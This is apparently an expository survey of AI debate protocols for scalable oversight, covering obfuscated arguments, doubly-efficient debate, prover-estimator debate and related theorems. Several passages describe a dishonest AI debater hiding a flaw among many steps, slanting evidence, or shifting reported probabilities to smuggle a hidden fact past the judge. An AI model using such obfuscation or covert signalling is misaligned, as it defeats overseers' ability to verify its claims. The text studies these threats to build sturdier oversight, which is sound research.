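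Suppose an AI called Alice solves a problem in 1,000 steps that only AIs understand, and each can be unpacked into 1,000 steps that a human can judge. The full human-judgeable argument has a million steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* analyses a kind of debate in which Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, a second AI called Bob disputes one, and Alice unpacks only that one, so she writes 2,000 steps in total. But if neither AI knows which of the original 1,000 steps is false, Bob needs all of them unpacked, which again takes a million steps.

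Debate could still establish more than a person could check alone. The argument may be far too long for a human to understand, provided it is small compared with the computing power available in training. However, Barnes and Christiano note that anyone able to check every step no longer needs a clever debate. The two AIs could instead write out their arguments in full, and a model that imitates a human checker could read them for flaws.

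The problem probably affects amplification too. Barnes said that the AI may be unable to answer some of the smaller questions a person asks it. People can't always tell a set of questions that leads to a wrong answer from one that leads to a right answer unless they work through both sets in full.

An AI that runs in polynomial time presumably couldn't solve the hardest problems in PSPACE anyway, so debate couldn't have produced the answers. Barnes and Christiano accept that the complaint about MA "might seem rather academic". But they were interested in questions the AI can answer, where they had hoped that an AI with a quick way of reaching the answer could use it to guide the judge through a small part of an enormous argument. Obfuscated arguments threaten that hope, because knowing the answer doesn't always help an AI find the flaw in an argument against it.

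### Experts without a short explanation

Human experts are often in the same position. An experienced physicist may be right to be 90% confident in an answer but unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Her reasoning is short because it uses concepts the layperson lacks. She may trust those concepts because they have worked on many problems, rather than because she can derive them from anything simpler.

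Barnes and Christiano describe two ways an honest expert can lose a debate when the debaters' computing power is limited. Every argument a layperson could follow may be so long and unfamiliar that the expert might miss an error in it. Or there may be an argument close enough to her own way of thinking that she would notice any flaw, but she can't convince the judge that she would.

Suppose a physicist says that tracking energy is an easier way to solve a certain puzzle than adding up forces, because it has worked better on the problems she has tried. In the interview with Filan, Barnes explained that in a debate, the physicist could in principle say that the method worked well on the first half of her past problems and on the second half, and invite her opponent to challenge either claim. But people remember the rule and forget most of the cases. An AI trained on a vast amount of text also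 retains what it learned without a record of which examples it learned from. Neither debater could then tell which half to challenge.

Barnes concluded that debate needs a supplement for knowledge of this kind, and she described an idea called imitative generalisation. An AI trained to recognise dog breeds from photographs in which every husky is standing in snow may learn that snow means "husky". With imitative generalisation, the AI instead searches for written instructions that let people label the photographs correctly, and people rate how plausible the instructions are before seeing any results. They would rate "a grey, fluffy dog with pointed ears" as more plausible than "a picture with snow in it". For harder subjects the instructions would be far too long to read, so AIs would debate them in parts. Barnes said that nobody yet had a version that seemed likely to work.

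### Can the judge learn to recognise such arguments?

Barnes and Christiano considered two features that might help judges recognize and reject obfuscated arguments, but honest arguments can have both. The first is that the argument doesn't match the debater's real reasons for holding the belief. Honest experts also have to leave out their real reasons when those rest on intuition. The second is that the argument is long and fails if any one step fails, which their physics examples show can also be true of honest arguments. Even experts can miss flaws in arguments they have every reason to check, as mathematicians did when they believed some incorrect proofs for years.

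One reader noticed that in a debate about a ball attached to a pole, the honest debater had doubted all the dishonest claims equally, as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false. He suggested that the honest side could start a second debate about whether the argument was of this suspicious kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons would again be hard to defend. For example, the debater might have solved many physics problems and simply feel that this approach would make things messy. If an expert can't explain to the judge why an argument looks suspicious, the argument still wins.

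How well this works may depend on the subject. Barnes told Filan that an obfuscated argument about mechanics might look a bit fishy to her, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

The 2024 discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* raised the possibility that obfuscated arguments work only in special circumstances. To hide a flaw, Alice has to spread the chance of error thinly over many claims. This is easy with the factors of a large number, but one commenter thought it might often be hard in ways that people could recognise. He suggested trying to build an obfuscated argument against a primality test to see what goes wrong. A reply described a weaker, more common case. When someone asks for the best plan, Alice may offer the best one she has found while knowing that more work would find a better one. People can test for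 this by giving Bob more computing power and seeing whether the verdict changes. Factoring is harder to deal with because extra effort produces nothing useful until it finds a factor.

The evidence that obfuscated arguments are common is fairly weak. Barnes and Christiano wrote that they could apparently construct one for every physics question they had studied, but Barnes told Filan that they "haven't robustly experimentally shown" this. They had produced a number of examples and judged them convincing, but had not systematically asked other experts to find the flaws. The factoring example shows that the problem exists, but how often it would arise in useful debates is still largely a matter of judgement.

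### Are honest arguments sturdier?

A true conclusion often has more support than it needs. If an argument's conclusion would still hold despite a few errors, it can be false only if the argument contains many errors, and random checks will find one of them quickly.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* works this out for a claim that is true if most of the published papers on it are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, she must have misjudged at least 17 of those 66. If Bob picks one of them at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of exposing her. With ten picks, he misses every error only about one time in 20.

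Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single error would overturn the majority, so Bob may have to check all 50 to find it, and checking ten would find it only one time in five. The paper argues that people should be very suspicious of arguments that depend this heavily on each piece of evidence when each piece needs a fuzzy human judgement. Later protocols build on this idea by letting Bob win if he shows that Alice's argument is too fragile.

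This is a good reason to distrust fragile arguments, but some true claims may have only fragile arguments to support them. Code with 1,000 functions may work only if every function is correct, and a mathematical proof normally needs all its lines. Barnes and Christiano had already accepted that debate could verify arguments robust enough to be correct unless they contain many flaws, but they believed many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments, or by ones short enough to check thoroughly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that, for any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box, finding a flaw takes more questions the more the best available argument depends on individual claims.

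### Ngo's case for debate

A few weeks after Barnes and Christiano published their findings, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that the results weren't too discouraging. The physics puzzles are deliberately counterintuitive and sometimes confuse even people with doctorates in physics. Someone who can solve a puzzle one way often can't judge a different solution. Leading physicists had not seen the transcripts, and he thought experts might be able to refute the misleading arguments after a few weeks of practice on such puzzles. Failures on these questions would then be weak evidence about debates on subjects that both debaters know thoroughly.

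Ngo also thought that Barnes and Christiano were asking too much of debate by wanting a method that could draw out everything an AI knows. People can't do that even with a cooperative human expert, because much human knowledge is vague or intuitive. He would consider debate useful if it gave reliable access to part of what an AI knows. To prevent disasters, it would only have to be accurate enough to detect plans that lead to them.

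Barnes and Christiano chose the more ambitious goal because, if an AI recommends a plan for its expected consequences, they want it to tell people what those consequences are. Someone who knows everything the AI knows can foresee when a plan would be harmful and train the AI not to propose plans like it. Someone with only partial access might lack the knowledge needed to foresee the harm. But Barnes partly conceded Ngo's view when she spoke to Filan. She said she was surer that knowing everything the AI knows would be enough than that it was necessary, and she hoped it wasn't necessary. She still found it a "scary position" for an AI to know many things that it isn't telling anyone.

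A commenter questioned Ngo's optimism for a different reason, arguing that an AI that searches hard enough for statements people rate highly will eventually find ones that mislead them in ways they can't understand. Ngo mostly agreed, but hoped that debate would raise the level of complexity at which this happens, and that people could use that extra range to find a method that scales further.

Ngo's most practical suggestion was to let debaters make predictions. The experiments had allowed only argument, and Ngo pointed out that people had argued for thousands of years but made little progress outside mathematics until they also began testing predictions. A test can settle a dispute even if nobody can find the flaw in the losing argument. In the ice cube example, the judge could melt one in a glass of water and watch the water level. Ngo expected predictions to help with dangerous AIs too,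 because harmful actions have consequences that people can verify. They would help less if clear evidence of harm appeared only after people had carried out the AI's plan.

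## What can be checked if the whole argument must be written out for a human?

A flaw can stay hidden when an argument is too long for the debaters to write out. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this by making one AI write out the whole argument, in steps that a person could judge one at a time. They call the method doubly-efficient debate because it limits the debaters' work as well as the judge's. It works as follows:

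1. Both AIs and the judge receive a question and written instructions for answering it. Some instructions call for ordinary computation and others for human judgement.
2. Alice writes down the result of every step. Where the instructions call for a judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
3. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
4. The judge reads that step and the earlier results it depends on. She redoes a computation herself, but she puts a question of judgement to a person. If the step is right, Alice wins. Otherwise, Bob wins.

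### A contract of 10,000 clauses

Suppose Alice is asked whether a lawyer would accept every clause of a 10,000-clause contract. Her instructions are to take the clauses in order and, for each one, record whether a lawyer would accept it and then whether all the clauses so far are acceptable. Her record has 20,000 entries, and the last one is her answer.

Suppose a lawyer would reject clause 6,212 because of a misplaced comma. Alice can still reach a final "yes" by recording that a lawyer would accept it. Bob then points to that entry, and the judge shows the clause to a lawyer. Alice could instead record the rejection but falsify the running result. Bob then points to the false result, and the judge can see the mistake without a lawyer.

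If a lawyer needs six minutes per clause, reading the whole contract takes 1,000 hours, while settling the debate takes six minutes.

Clauses can also conflict with each other, so the instructions could ask Alice to write a verdict on every pair, almost 50 million in all. The lawyer would still judge only one pair. But if judging a clause always required rereading the whole contract, a single question would take 1,000 hours and the debate would save no time.

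### The three costs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure a protocol by how long the honest debater has to work, how long the judge has to work, and how many questions the judge puts to people. Let T be the number of steps in the written argument and l the length of a question to a person. If people always give the same answer to the same question, their theorem gives these costs, up to constant factors:

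- The honest debater's time is T log T. This is only slightly more than it takes to carry out the instructions once.
- The judge's time is l log T, because she has to find the disputed step and read what it depends on. For the contract, 15 bits are enough to identify one of the 20,000 entries.
- The number of questions to people is constant, however long the argument is. In this protocol it is at most one.

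The honest AI always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the original theory of debate, the honest AI might have needed unlimited computing power too.

Only the judge's questions take up people's time, because the AIs have learned to predict human answers. During training, the AIs can therefore argue about very long computations while needing only one human answer per debate. After training, the AIs still debate, but no people take part. Users trust Alice's output unless Bob points to a flaw, so they depend on Bob having learned to find flaws and continuing to report them.

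### Why a hidden flaw loses

An obfuscated argument succeeds because Bob can't find the false step, even though he knows there is one. In doubly-efficient debate, he can find it by carrying out the instructions himself and comparing his results with Alice's. This takes him about as long as it takes an honest Alice to write the record. A dishonest Alice has only T places to put the error, however much computing power she uses to choose among them.

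The false argument that RSA-2048 has no prime factors would fail under these rules. Alice could no longer assert that a huge range contains no factor, because nobody could judge that in one step. If the instructions were to try every possible factor up to the number's square root, she would have to write more than 10³⁰⁰ lines.

Bob also has to predict human answers very accurately. Suppose he is right about 99% of the clauses in the contract, and Alice has lied about only one. He will disagree with her about roughly 100 clauses where she is right. If he can't tell these from the real error, he has about a 1% chance of picking the clause she lied about. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their model may overstate how well the AIs can predict people, and leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

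### When people give different answers

A second theorem covers judgements that vary between people, as when seven lawyers out of ten might accept a clause that the other three would reject. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would say "yes", such as 70%. Later steps may depend on the answer, so the two AIs draw one at random using that probability. Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and they keep the fractional part of the sum. If the numbers are 0.8 and 0.6, the sum is 1.4 and the result is 0.4, which is below 0.7, so they record a "yes". Separate copies of the AIs supply the numbers, so neither side can adjust its number to the other's, and the draw is fair if either side is honest.

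Bob can stop the debate at any step and dispute Alice's probability. The judge then asks many people the question. If Alice said 70% and only 40% of them answer "yes", Bob wins.

A poll can't detect very small errors, and these can add up over a long argument. Suppose the lawyer has a 99.99% chance of accepting each of the 10,000 clauses and must accept all of them for the contract to pass. The contract then has about a 37% chance of passing. If Alice reports 99.995% for each clause, the calculated chance rises to 61%, although each report is off by only 0.005 percentage points.

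The theorem therefore depends on a number K, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to changes in the human answers. If no human answer's probability changes by more than δ, the final answer's probability must change by less than Kδ. For the contract whose result depends on every clause, K is above 4,000. The number of questions to people grows with K², so the method saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of T, which is about 141 for 20,000 entries. K is much smaller when the result doesn't depend on every clause. Suppose the question is whether most clauses are clearly worded, and each clause has a 97% chance of a "yes". Those chances would have to fall to about 50% before the result changed, so K is about 2.

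Even when K is 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step. A sharper standard bound on sampling error would reduce this about sixfold, but that still leaves more than three million. The number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, which is the theorem's achievement, but nobody could run the protocol with real people at this scale.

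The honest AI also no longer wins every time, but it has at least a 60% chance of winning each debate. Even at 60%, the majority verdict of 101 separate debates would be right about 98% of the time.

### Solutions the AI proposes itself

In the first two settings, the instructions came from a person. In a third, a researcher only asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice proposes a plan for reviewing the evidence, justifies each step and carries the plan out. The judge's instructions are to check that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, and then to follow the plan. Bob can dispute any step of the justification or the review.

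Alice's plan and justification serve as a witness, as in NP, except that checking them may require human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the work required is essentially the same as before, whether human answers are fixed or vary. However, they count the AIs' work only once the AIs have the plan, and finding a good plan may be much harder than defending it. If Bob wins, he has shown that this plan or review fails, but a better plan may still exist.

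### Arguments too long to write

Doubly-efficient debate can only confirm answers that a person could confirm by reading the whole argument with enough time and care. This keeps it within the limit that Barnes and Christiano accepted for debaters with limited computing power.

The written argument may be far longer than the AI's own reasoning. Suppose an AI that has learned from millions of court cases can tell within 10,000 steps that a clause will cause disputes. A person could only judge this by going through a large share of those cases. If the number of lines Alice must write is the square of the number of steps the AI took, she has to write 100 million lines, which may be feasible. If it is the tenth power, she has to write 10⁴⁰ lines, which is impossible. Both growth rates are polynomial, so both count as efficient under the theorem.

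With enough paper, a person could redo any AI computation by hand, one arithmetic step at a time. This would confirm that the calculations led to the AI's answer, but it wouldn't give the person any reason to think the answer is right.

A shorter argument, with steps that only another AI can judge, could bring back the obfuscation problem.

### Random and systematic errors

Asking more lawyers reduces random errors, such as a tired lawyer's oversight, but not systematic errors, which all the lawyers share. For example, every available lawyer may have learned from the same textbook, which is wrong about one kind of clause.

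Bob may know that a clause of this kind is void, but he will lose if he challenges it, because the judge compares Alice's record with what the lawyers say. The theorems guarantee that the verdict matches the result of following the instructions with these lawyers' answers, but not that the answers are right.

An AI can also exploit a systematic error. If lawyers always accept a certain kind of bad clause, the AI can learn this and write contracts full of such clauses. Mistakes caused by tiredness are harder to exploit because the AI can't predict which lawyer will be tired.

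A small systematic bias may do little harm if the result is not very sensitive to it. Suppose K is 2 and the lawyers' shared bias changes the probability of each answer by at most one percentage point. By the definition of K, the probability of the final answer changes by less than two points. This bound does not protect against the textbook error, which may turn an almost certain "no" into an almost certain "yes".

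Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the general problem open. They ask whether debate could still work if people gave wrong answers to a limited set of questions, chosen either at random or in the worst possible way. They also note that developers commonly train a model to imitate human judgements from a limited sample, then use it in place of people. Such a model's mistakes are likely to be systematic, meaning it will tend to repeat them however often the judge asks.

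### What a correct verdict can conceal

Even if the judge makes no mistakes and the verdict is right, Alice may have used the debate for another purpose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is by choosing evidence that also suggests the owner neglected its maintenance. Nobody asked about maintenance, so the debate doesn't test that suggestion.

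When a question has several correct answers, the one an AI gives can carry extra information. Suppose a contract has four faulty clauses, three in the first half and one in the second, and an AI has to name one of them. If it searches at random, it will name a clause in the first half 75% of the time, so its answer is a clue about which half has more faults. An AI that chooses where to search can also use its answer to convey other information.

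Holland and colleagues apply this idea to the version of doubly-efficient debate in which human answers vary. Alice knows whether a hidden fact is true. She raises every probability she reports by a small amount Δ if it is true and lowers it by Δ if it is false. When K is 1, she can shift her reports by almost 1/2,400 (about 0.04 percentage points) and still keep her chance of winning within 1.5 percentage points of the chance that the computation ends in "yes". Bob won't notice shifts this small, and even if he did, a poll wouldn't confirm them.

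Someone who reads the whole record can still detect the shifts if the record is long enough. With 5.76 million judgements, each close to evenly balanced, a shift of 1/2,400 adds or removes about 2,400 "yes" answers, while chance typically changes the total by about 1,200. A reader who knew what total to expect could be almost certain which way Alice had shifted her reports. In general, for T judgements each shifted by Δ, the signal grows with ΔT and the noise with √T. The paper proves that the information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it reaches a fixed share of what there is to learn.

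This result requires every step to have a probability between 1% and 99%. Alice has no such freedom in ordinary computation, so a real debate would need millions of uncertain judgements before shifts this small revealed much. The result also measures how much information the record contains, which a human reader might never notice, though another AI reading stored records might. The bridge example may be the more practical worry, because choosing evidence to influence a reader doesn't require a long record.

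As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last W steps. With K at 1 and W at 10,000, this exposes constant shifts of 1/15,000 or more. An honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time when the right answer is "yes", while one who shifts her reports this much wins less than 1% of the time. But the judge has to poll people about all 10,000 steps, which would take about 600 billion human answers under the paper's rules. Alice could also get past the test by alternating shifts up and down in a pattern that depends on the hidden fact, since the shifts would average to zero. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the constant shifts they study.

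### Proving a case without revealing it

Alice may also have good reasons to keep part of her argument secret. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes an AI that uses an employee's medical records to assess whether he is fit to work at heights. His employer needs to know whether the assessment is sound but shouldn't see the records. A company may also want to prove that a new drug molecule passes its safety tests without revealing the molecule's structure.

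A zero-knowledge proof convinces a judge that a claim is true and reveals nothing else, as in the test with the coloured balls. Cryptographers can build such proofs for any problem in NP under standard assumptions. But Chiesa and colleagues prove that this isn't always possible when checking the claim requires putting questions to a black box, such as a physician or a laboratory. Their result holds even when the judge may take much longer than the computation itself, whereas doubly-efficient debate was designed to save the judge's time.

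A simplified version of the drug example shows how their proof works. Suppose there are 2ᵐ possible molecules and m tests, with each test result an independent coin toss. Alice claims that some molecule passes all the tests. There is about a 37% chance that none does. In that case, a dishonest Alice can pick a molecule at random, pretend it passed everything and otherwise behave exactly as an honest AI would.

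The judge has to reject this claim but accept the same messages if the molecule really did pass. The two cases differ only in that molecule's test results, so she has to ask the laboratory for at least one of those results, and to do that she has to know which molecule it is. An honest Alice with a real molecule would therefore have to let her find out what it is.

Adding an opponent, Bob, doesn't always help Alice keep her secret. If both AIs know the secret, the dishonest one can tell the judge. If only Alice knows it, we can treat Bob and the judge as a single judge who questions Alice, and the same proof applies. An opponent can still greatly reduce how much the judge has to check.

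The result shows that no method works for every claim of this kind, but a private proof could still exist for a claim with more structure. Real test results are not independent coin tosses, and a physician's answer to a general question may reveal little about any particular patient.

Chiesa and colleagues also get around the problem by having the laboratory add a digital signature to each result, which anyone can check but only the laboratory can produce. Alice can then give an ordinary zero-knowledge proof that she has a molecule and a complete set of signed results showing that it passed. The judge doesn't need to contact the laboratory about the molecule, so she never has to learn what it is. The method assumes that certain standard cryptographic functions are secure. It needs no opponent, and the judge's work grows only slowly with the length of the computation.

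The laboratory still sees the molecule, and everyone has to trust it to sign only genuine results and keep its signing key private. Alice also needs a real signed answer for every question, whereas in doubly-efficient debate she can predict the answers. Getting these answers may take little work if they come from a machine or a database. For the 10,000-clause contract, a lawyer would have to read and sign a verdict on every clause, which would again take 1,000 hours. A signature proves only that the lawyer gave the answer, so it doesn't protect against errors that all lawyers share.

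## Can a debate stop hidden flaws from winning without writing everything out?

Doubly-efficient debate exposes hidden flaws by making Alice write out every step, which is impossible for some arguments. Repeatedly halving the argument avoids writing it all out, but Bob has to point to the false half, and he may not know which it is. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in June 2025 and corrected in July 2026, still splits the argument, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. Alice then has to find a mistake in his estimates.

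Similarly, code reviewers who can't find a bug but can tell where bugs are likely ask for more tests. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. It is probably full of bugs, but neither the reviewer nor the programmer knows where they are. A reviewer who can't name a bug would lose an ordinary debate, but in prover-estimator debate he can give each part of the code a modest chance of being wrong. The programmer then gains nothing unless she can tell which of his estimates is off.

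### One debate, step by step

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives the probability that the right answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. Alice splits the claim into subclaims. A rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true", determines whether the claim is true.
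4. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
5. A random draw using Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and the rule turns these marks into a result for the whole claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the AIs repeat steps 2 to 5 for it.
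7. After a fixed number of splits, a person judges the subclaim that remains. Alice gains or loses in the same way, with the person's verdict in place of the random draw.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a 60% chance of being true and Alice says this is too low. She gains 0.4 if the draw makes the claim true and loses 0.6 if it makes it false. If Bob's estimates for the subclaims also imply 60%, her gains and losses average to zero. If they imply 100%, she always gains 0.4. Step 5 therefore penalises Bob when his estimate for the whole claim is inconsistent with his estimates for the subclaims.

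Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise each round, so the human judgement counts the most. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw using Bob's first probability matches her answer.

The final judgement may require part of Alice's argument, such as the result she claims for one step. As in cross-examination, the protocol gets this from a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate, so she can't change her argument to suit the question.

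### One flaw among ten subclaims

Suppose both AIs know that Alice's claim is false. She splits it into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither AI knows which, as with the ranges of possible factors of RSA-2048. Bob is certain that the whole claim is false, but he gives each subclaim only a 1/10 chance of being false.

Alice picks a subclaim and says Bob's 90% is too low. Leaving aside the changing stakes, she gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten. She loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing.

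She could split the subclaim into ten more and hide the possible flaw again. Bob would then give each new subclaim a 1/100 chance of being false, so she could gain at most 0.01 from a true one. The more subclaims she hides the flaw among, the closer Bob's estimates are to the truth for almost every subclaim she could pick.

Bob's ten estimates also have to be consistent with his view that the whole claim is false. If he treated the subclaims as independent, there would be a 35% chance that all ten were true. So he makes each estimate depend on the earlier ones. The first subclaim has a 1/10 chance of being false. If it is true, the second has a 1/9 chance, and so on. If the first nine are all true, the tenth is certainly false. Each subclaim still has a 1/10 chance overall, but every draw now contains exactly one false subclaim.

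Most arguments are less tidy than this, and Bob may not know how many flaws there are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that good enough estimates exist anyway. They start by having Bob treat every combination of true and false subclaims as equally likely. They then look for a test that Alice could run to tell his estimates from the truth, averaged over many questions. If there is one, they adjust the estimates to reduce the difference and look again. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test remains, so Alice can't reliably tell which estimates are too high or too low.

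This final Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice if each split has few subclaims. The limit on his computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per split because he has to track every combination of them, and 20 subclaims have over a million combinations.

This construction proves that a suitable Bob exists, but nobody can carry it out in practice, because each adjustment requires knowing the true answers. Such a Bob has to be found through training instead.

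### Stability

If Bob can win by raising vague doubts, he could also use them against true claims. Whether this works depends on how much doubt about the whole claim results from small doubts about each part.

Suppose Bob gives each subclaim a probability of at most ε of being wrong, and can correlate these errors however he likes. The argument has stability ρ if the conclusion's probability of being wrong can never exceed ρε. A lower ρ means a sturdier argument.

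For example, suppose a regulator accepts that a drug works if more than half of 12 trials are sound and favourable. Eight of them are, so two of those eight would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. Bob can say there is a 20% chance that two of the eight are wrong, with every pair equally likely. Each trial belongs to a quarter of the pairs, so he gives each one only a 5% chance of being wrong, but gives the conclusion a 20% chance.

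He can't do better. With a 5% doubt about each of eight trials, the average number of wrong trials is 0.4. Overturning the conclusion takes at least two wrong trials, so it can happen at most 20% of the time. The doubt about the conclusion is at most four times the doubt about each trial, so the stability is 4. If all 12 trials were favourable, overturning the conclusion would take six errors, and the stability would be 2.

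### The error in the 2025 preprint

The main theorem of the 2025 preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined the revised paper as authors.

The original definition considered only small changes in Bob's conditional probabilities, meaning his estimate for each subclaim given the earlier ones. This left out some of his most effective strategies. In the drug example, Bob thinks that wrong trials come in pairs. If he learns that the first of the eight trials is wrong and the next six are right, he is certain that the last is wrong. This conditional estimate is as far from the truth as it could be, although his overall doubt about each trial is only 5%. The corrected definition limits only the overall doubt about each subclaim, so it covers estimates like this one.

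The correction makes stability harder to achieve. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving described a stable argument as one where 90% confidence in each subclaim might mean 95% confidence in the main claim, so the main claim would be less doubtful than its subclaims. Under the corrected definition, Bob can say there is a 10% chance that all the evidence is wrong at once, which limits confidence in the main claim to 90%. Stability therefore can't be below 1 for any conclusion that errors could overturn.

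Extra evidence still helps, but only up to a point. The 2025 work proved that enough independent evidence for each human judgement would make an argument stable under the original definition. Under the corrected definition, a conclusion that depends on a majority of the pieces of evidence has a stability of about 2 when all of them support it, however many there are. Even if the evidence is independent, this definition lets Bob doubt all of it together.

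### What the theorems guarantee

The completeness theorem covers an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim and whose argument has stability at most ρ at every split. If the debate has d splits, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), even against a Bob with unlimited computing power. For ρ = 4 and d = 5, this minimum is 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096.

The drug example shows why Bob can't avoid it. With only one split, the stakes are 1/16 for the first answer, 1/4 for the comparison between the whole and its parts, and 1 for the human judgement. Suppose Alice truthfully answers that the drug works.

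| What Bob does | First answer | Comparison | Human judgement | Alice's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Says 60%, then tells the truth about the trials | 0.0375 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1375 |
| Says 60%, then doubts the trials enough to match | 0.0375 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1375 |

Saying 60% spares Bob a loss of 0.025 at first but loses him 0.1 later. If he then tells the truth about the trials, his estimates for the parts imply 100%, and Alice gains 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1. If he wants them to imply 60%, he has to express 10% doubt about at least one favourable trial. Alice picks that trial, a person confirms it, and she gains 0.1. Stability limits how thinly Bob can spread a lie across the trials, and the stakes rise just fast enough to offset this.

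The soundness theorem covers every other Alice. Whatever she does, some Bob with the moderately greater computing power described above can limit her average score to slightly more than the margin times the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob can bring the limit closer to that product by using more computation. An Alice who is right 70% of the time can average only about 70% of 1/4,096. The limit holds even if her arguments are unstable and contain subclaims that neither AI can answer.

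The soundness guarantee holds on average over many questions. Alice may still score well in one debate about a false claim, so the judge can't tell from a single score whether to believe her. The scores are meant as a training signal that gives her an incentive to answer correctly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the intended result of training as a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds as well as he can. If at least 99% of questions have arguments that are stable enough, and Alice can answer all the subclaims for at least 99% of questions, then at equilibrium she answers fewer than 5% of all questions wrongly. But with a margin of 1/4,096, this requires play so close to perfect that neither AI could improve its average score by more than about 1/410,000.

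### Why a chain of necessary steps gains little

Suppose an argument needs all ten of its steps. Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong, and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. His doubt is then 10% for each step and 100% for the conclusion, so the stability is 10. In general, a claim that needs all q of its subclaims has stability q.

If Alice splits such a claim into ten parts, then splits each part into ten again, for five rounds in total, the full argument has 100,000 final steps and her guaranteed margin is only one in a million. Splitting in half each time doesn't help much, because a chain of 1,024 steps takes ten halvings and leaves a margin of 1/2,048. In both cases the margin shrinks at least as fast as the argument grows, so people may as well check the steps directly.

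An argument built like the drug example does better. Five splits into 12 parts give 248,832 final claims, but the margin is still 1/4,096.

Barnes pointed out in a comment on the 2025 post that its definition of stability ruled out any argument where errors can build up, such as a proof that needs every step. The corrected theorem allows these arguments, but the margin is so small that splitting them saves almost nothing.

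### True claims that the protocol rejects

Some true claims have no stable argument that an AI can find. Bob can then give many subclaims slightly low probabilities, and Alice can't earn enough by correcting any one of them. The protocol rejects her argument as it would a false one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments for them are this delicate. They describe stability as a requirement for usefulness, not safety. Without stability, people lose some correct answers, but a dishonest Alice still can't expect to gain by lying. Anyone who defines alignment by the judge's approval will have to decide how to classify correct but rejected answers.

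Alice needs only one stable argument, and training should steer her towards it if it exists. For example, a programmer who can't defend a long chain of reasoning about her code might offer a wide range of tests instead. If the case for the code would hold even if several tests were misleading, Bob's uncertainty about each one weakens it only slightly.

Barnes praised the technical work, but she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, because people could always have stayed safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was telling honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones, and she didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. Jacob Pfau, another AI safety researcher, suggested that the result should matter to most people who knew about the problem, because it shows that obfuscation threatens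 only completeness.

Barnes seems right that the original problem remains. But ignoring suspicious arguments requires a judge who can recognise them, and her experiments suggested this would be hard. Prover-estimator debate is real progress because it removes debaters' incentive to use such arguments without needing the judge to recognise them.

Barnes described two remaining hopes. One is that the problem rarely comes up in practice. She thought the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have built sturdier arguments from independent lines of evidence. The other is a protocol that checks whether the AIs understand a subject well enough to know which part of an argument would contain a flaw. Mathematicians have this kind of understanding of primality tests but not of factoring.

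To find out how often stable arguments exist, Pfau suggested debates about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters see the textbook's proof, but the judge doesn't. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural or clear. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

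### Letting a weighted lottery choose

Chen, Li and Xun also worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem, which they presented in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Bob no longer estimates whether Alice's subclaims are true. Each round works as follows:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. Her answers must imply the claim she is defending, or she loses.
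2. Bob calculates how easily errors in these answers could overturn the claim. If the result is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with a higher chance for those that matter more. This becomes the next claim.

After the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

Bob gives each subclaim a weight, then picks one subclaim with chances proportional to the weights. He makes the total weight as small as he can while keeping the weights in every set of errors that could overturn the claim adding up to at least 1. This smallest total is the stability of the argument. For the drug, he gives each of the eight favourable trials a weight of 1/2, so any two add up to 1 and all eight add up to 4. If Alice's claim is false, her wrong answers have a total weight of at least 1 out of 4, so Bob picks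 one of them at least a quarter of the time.

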